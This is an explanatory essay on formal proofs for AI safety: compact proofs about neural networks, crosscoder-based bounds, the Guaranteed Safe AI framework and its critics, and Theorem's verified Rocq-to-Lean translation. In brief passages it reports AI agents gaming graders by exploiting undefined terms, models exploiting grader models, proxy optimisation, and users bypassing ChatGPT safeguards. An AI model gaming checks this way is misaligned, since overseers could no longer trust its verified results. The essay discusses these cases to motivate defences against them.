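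In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's new executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, there's a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

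Yip and colleagues built on a study of modular addition by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In July 2025 Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that models are too complex and messy for interpretability to show robustly that, say, a model isn't deceptive. Nanda thinks no other approach will show this either, so developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. Nanda still values partial understanding for testing and monitoring models.

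### Changing the network to fit the proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had anticipated part of ARC's objection. In the conclusion of the Max-of-K paper, they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. This would deal with the noise, but the result would no longer be a proof.

In the 2025 podcast, Gross said he doesn't expect compact proofs about models as companies now deploy them, beyond running the model and merging a few nearly identical cases. He sees no fundamental obstacle if developers retrain their models to make such proofs possible, but he expects this to be very difficult.

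The first step would be to fine-tune a network until the noise that does nothing disappears. Gross was advising projects on this at the time. The next step deals with parts of the network that matter for one task but should not affect another. Networks keep these apart by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but a prover has to compare every pair to confirm it. If the directions followed a systematic rule, the prover could bound their overlap without comparing every pair.

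This reply accepts ARC's point about ordinary networks. Guarantees obtained this way would also require a lot of resources, and Gross suggested the approach only for uses with extremely high stakes. Even for those, he would usually prefer to prove things about code that a model has written.

### Proofs from crosscoders

Agrawal and Gross also worked on automating the proofs, using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a small network trained to describe a larger network's internal activity, across many layers at once, as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers can train one on any model, so a general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would remove the need to write each proof by hand.

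*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), whose authors include Yip, Agrawal and Gross, gives such a recipe. The prover first calculates how well the model would perform if the crosscoder described it perfectly, then bounds the crosscoder's error one layer at a time:

error at this layer ≤ K × error at the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. To bound the new error with little compute, the prover runs each feature through the layer separately and adds up the results. This sum is inaccurate to the extent that features interact, for example when two of them affect the same neuron.

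The recipe works in principle, and its bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer, but they are vacuous for a full model. When the project was four weeks old, Gross told Filan to expect this and admitted that such a proof might need as much computation as brute force.

The paper presents its measure of interaction as the main result. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for only 30% of the total feature activity there. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. In one middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder preserved, compared with 10% before this training. The training changed only the crosscoder, not the model, so it doesn't test Gross's proposal to retrain models.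 The work does show that a failed proof can yield a useful measure of what an explanation leaves out.

### What AI theorem provers could change

Proof length doesn't include the effort of finding a proof, so AI could do the work that Yip and colleagues describe without making the proofs longer. AI can already find hard proofs. As Gross told Filan, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the proof assistant Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs.

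But a better prover can find a short proof only if one exists. The Max-of-K paper conjectures that there is often no short reason why the noise in a network stays harmless.

AI is more likely to help where people are missing an idea. Gross said that checking a large set of random directions without comparing every pair would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, and an AI system might solve them. It might also find a way to calculate, with little compute, how the boxes' errors cancel in the modular addition networks. These networks are small enough to measure completely, so they would make a good test. If strong provers kept failing to tighten the bounds even there, that would be evidence for ARC's view.

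## Guaranteed Safe AI and the turn to verifying code

Guaranteed Safe AI is a research programme that pursues the hope that proofs could one day certify real AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, used the name for a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The seventeen authors, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss the failures that matter. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got past its safeguards within a day of its release.

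### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. For a machine that makes DNA, the world model would relate molecules to disease, the specification would cap the risk from any sequence, and the verifier would have to show that a requested sequence stays under the cap.

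The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Then the system stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

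None of this requires anyone to understand how the AI works, since the verifier can check the network's outputs without examining its internals. Dalrymple and colleagues mention interpretability mainly as an alternative to their approach. Someone could use automated tools to extract an understandable policy from a network, then prove that the policy is safe without a separate world model. They suspect that this may be harder, because a policy can be more complex than the world it operates in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

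Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give interpretability a larger role in an earlier proposal, *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker. The checker can be short, and one existing example is 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of this software would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They argue that networks are very good at learning, but that ordinary code can run the algorithms they find just as efficiently. Automated interpretability tools would extract the algorithm from the trained network and rewrite it as verified code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool turned a network that adds numbers into a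 Python program. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

Extracting the algorithm and discarding the network avoids having to bound the noise in the network's weights, which a compact proof requires. But the new program may behave differently from the network, and a network that adds numbers is far easier to rewrite as a program than a language model is.

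Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, since computers have only finitely many states. A capable enough adversary may find the violation. But the only proof that a large system is safe may be a brute-force check of every state, which nobody could finish, so proof length matters here too.

Louis Jaburi presented the paper by Gross and colleagues at the monthly Guaranteed Safe AI seminars. The paper connects to the framework mainly through the verifier. The cubic proof's lower bound of about 95% accuracy on Max-of-K gives a sound upper bound on the failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of bound near the top of their scale of verifiers. But the theorem has no world model, only a uniform distribution over short lists of numbers, and its specification is to pick the largest number. Without a world model, one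 can only verify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and most safety questions are about the consequences of those outputs.

### What would one prove about a chatbot?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would take a reliable way of reading beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Simpler proxies are available, but a system that optimises hard for a proxy tends to find the cases where the proxy differs from the real goal.

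When Filan raised this problem, Gross answered that the specification matters less the shorter the proof is. Suppose the proxy for safety is that another language model calls the output safe, which nobody should accept as a definition of safety. A very short proof that a model passes this check would still show which parts of the model make it pass, and Gross hopes that these are also the parts that matter for real safety. People could then read the proof to see whether the outputs pass because they are safe.

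Gross also gave an example of how much a modest theorem can imply. A proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" also proves that attackers can't run arbitrary code in it, because such code could print documents. A proof that unwanted printing is very rare wouldn't establish this.

Filan returned to his worry about rare catastrophes and also worried about outputs that only look good. For rare inputs, Gross suggested proving the theorem over a much wider distribution, such as all texts up to a certain length, with a judge model checking each output for, say, instructions for making a bomb. This would help if the theorem covered every text, but a guarantee about the average text would be nearly useless. Almost all random texts are gibberish, so a theorem that held for 99.9% of them could still leave out everything a person would ever type.

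Gross said that people who understood what makes outputs look good would have more ways to deal with outputs that only look good. Filan replied that the best explanation of a very capable system would probably still involve a lot of optimisation. He added that a compact proof now seemed so powerful that he had become more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross agreed that his pessimism was warranted.

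The Max-of-K results are also a reason for caution, because the cubic proof is short but leaves out the network's preference for larger numbers. Gross's answer therefore depends on proofs that are much more compact relative to the model.

### The objection that proofs are not about the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has strong guarantees about how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program was free of certain bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about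 80% of the risk.

Living things are harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs long before it can help with such models. Even with a valid proof, a buyer can't easily confirm that the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using over the internet, is the one the proof describes.

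A co-author of the framework paper answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A proof that relies on the model's predictions is sound as long as they are all true, even if they are imprecise. To rule out infection by a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins would help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling tiny patches of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The check would err on the side of safety, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. To match proofs to machines, the co-author suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

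This makes the problem easier partly by narrowing the specification. Dickson had also mentioned using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert DNA directly into human cells, which a test of whether a virus can enter cells doesn't cover. On the other hand, Dickson takes supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero, while Dalrymple and colleagues also accept bounds on the probability of failure.

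A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that cautious models could be sound and still informative. The commenter also argued that monitoring a system for anomalies, which supporters recommend, would be pointless if they had a guarantee. The remark about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't. The doubt about cautious models is more serious, because worst-case allowances made some bounds in Max-of-K very weak even though the "world" was only 64 numbers.

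Dickson doesn't expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform, and the co-author doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots either, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Both see more promise in verified software for critical infrastructure. In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro pointed out that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary software.

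### From models to code

Gross took a similar position in March 2025. When Filan asked whether it makes more sense to prove things about an AI or about its outputs, Gross chose the outputs. He argued that high-stakes systems should be as predictable as possible, so engineers probably shouldn't put a general language model in a critical part of one. They could have the model write a much smaller program for the job and prove things about that program. Such a program can also avoid the countless interactions that, in ARC's view, make proofs about large networks unworkable.

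If people needed guarantees about a messy model, Gross would eventually have an AI write a new version from scratch that follows the same principles and is easier to verify. This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed.

Filan objected that planes still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, apparently because nobody can write programs that do these jobs as well. Some critical systems may therefore need a messy component that nobody can verify. Gross answered that a guarantee would then require another system that understands the messy one well enough to explain why it works, and he found it plausible that high-stakes uses will need this.

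Proofs about software are usually long and tedious rather than deep. Gross estimated that they have traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines for every line of code. For Linux, with about 30 million lines, that means at least 300 million lines of proof. He thought the AI models of early 2025 could already reason well enough for most such proofs, and the remaining work was mostly engineering. Proof assistants also need to become faster. In his doctoral thesis, Gross calculated that one verification would have taken over 4 million years.

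He and Agrawal were then founding a company to automate this work. VentureBeat reports that the company, Theorem, came out of the start-up programme Y Combinator in spring 2025 and later raised $6 million in seed funding. Agrawal works on training the AI models that produce the proofs. In the same article, Agrawal said the company aims to let everyone oversee AI that is more capable than an average software engineer, and "really harness the capabilities of a Linus Torvalds-level AI", referring to the creator of Linux. Theorem says on its website that its goal is AI that can verify programs as well as it writes Python.

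### One specification for many translations

In February 2026 Theorem published *lf-lean*, an account of how AI agents translated *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. The project translated all 1,276 statements in the book and proved each translation equivalent to the original. The agents completed 1,237 without help. People solved six very difficult statements by hand in about 15 hours, or two person-days, which let the agents finish the remaining 33. Theorem estimates that doing the whole job by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years.

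Normally, the more code AI writes, the more people have to review. Theorem's alternative is for people to review a specification generator once. This is a program that takes any instance of a task and returns the theorem that a correct solution must satisfy. In *lf-lean* the process goes as follows:

1. The generator reads a piece of Rocq code and derives the theorem.
2. An AI agent writes a Lean translation.
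3. Existing software converts the translation back into Rocq.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the converted version is equivalent to the original.
5. A grader rejects the proof if it is invalid, proves a different theorem, or relies on extra assumptions.

The same generator works for other Rocq code, so the effort of reviewing it doesn't grow with the number of translations.

Under the standard definition of "equivalent", any two true statements can count as equivalent, so "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct" if the compiler is correct. The generator therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. The grader has to stop agents from exploiting undefined terms. If the original lists the properties of the real numbers without defining them, an agent could define them as an empty set, which contradicts the listed properties, and then prove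 anything from the contradiction.

Theorem produced all these figures itself, and the comparison with human effort is less impressive than it sounds. The two person-days cover only the six statements that people solved by hand, not the work of building the generator and the agents. The estimate of 2.75 person-years is also doubtful. About 2.5 of those years are for the proofs, which Theorem describes as the time needed for 215,000 lines of proof at a historical rate of 2,558 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, 215,000 lines would take about 84 person-years. An estimate of 2.5 years roughly fits the 6,000 lines of statements in the book.

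Theorem acknowledges that textbook problems aren't real-world software engineering and that the statements were probably in the models' training data. It replies that proving a translation correct is a different task from proving the original statement. The book does resemble real software in that over 90% of its statements depend on earlier ones. Agents that tried to handle more than nine dependencies at once always failed, so the company gave them the parts they had already verified and had them add one statement at a time.

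Translation also avoids most of the specification problem, because the original code defines what counts as correct. Dalrymple and colleagues' first example of Guaranteed Safe AI is translating code from C to Rust, with equivalence as a large part of the specification. But a faithful translation preserves any mistakes in the original, and new software has no original to compare it with. Theorem answers that much of the work on a complex codebase consists of changes that preserve existing behaviour, such as making code faster.

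Even people who favour this approach consider specification the main obstacle. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026) recommends formal methods for auditing AI-written code, but says that nobody has come close to making specifications easy enough to write. It also warns that code can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to specify. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety, partly because relying on such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

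### Agrawal's view after the turn

The post on *lf-lean* is better evidence of Agrawal's own thinking than the earlier papers. According to its note on contributions, Agrawal co-led the project, developed the framework of specification generators and wrote the post. In it, Agrawal mainly argues that once AI writes code faster than people can review it, verified software may become easier to scale than unverified software. Agrawal also recommends proofs as a training signal for AI, because unit tests give little feedback and models can learn to exploit other models that grade them.

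This closely resembles the joint argument for compact proofs, except that those grade explanations of networks, while Theorem's proofs grade code.

The post doesn't discuss interpretability, so it isn't evidence that Agrawal has given up on it or shares Gross's view that outputs are the better target. Agrawal also co-authored the 2026 paper on crosscoder features, although that project was already under way when Agrawal and Gross were founding the company.
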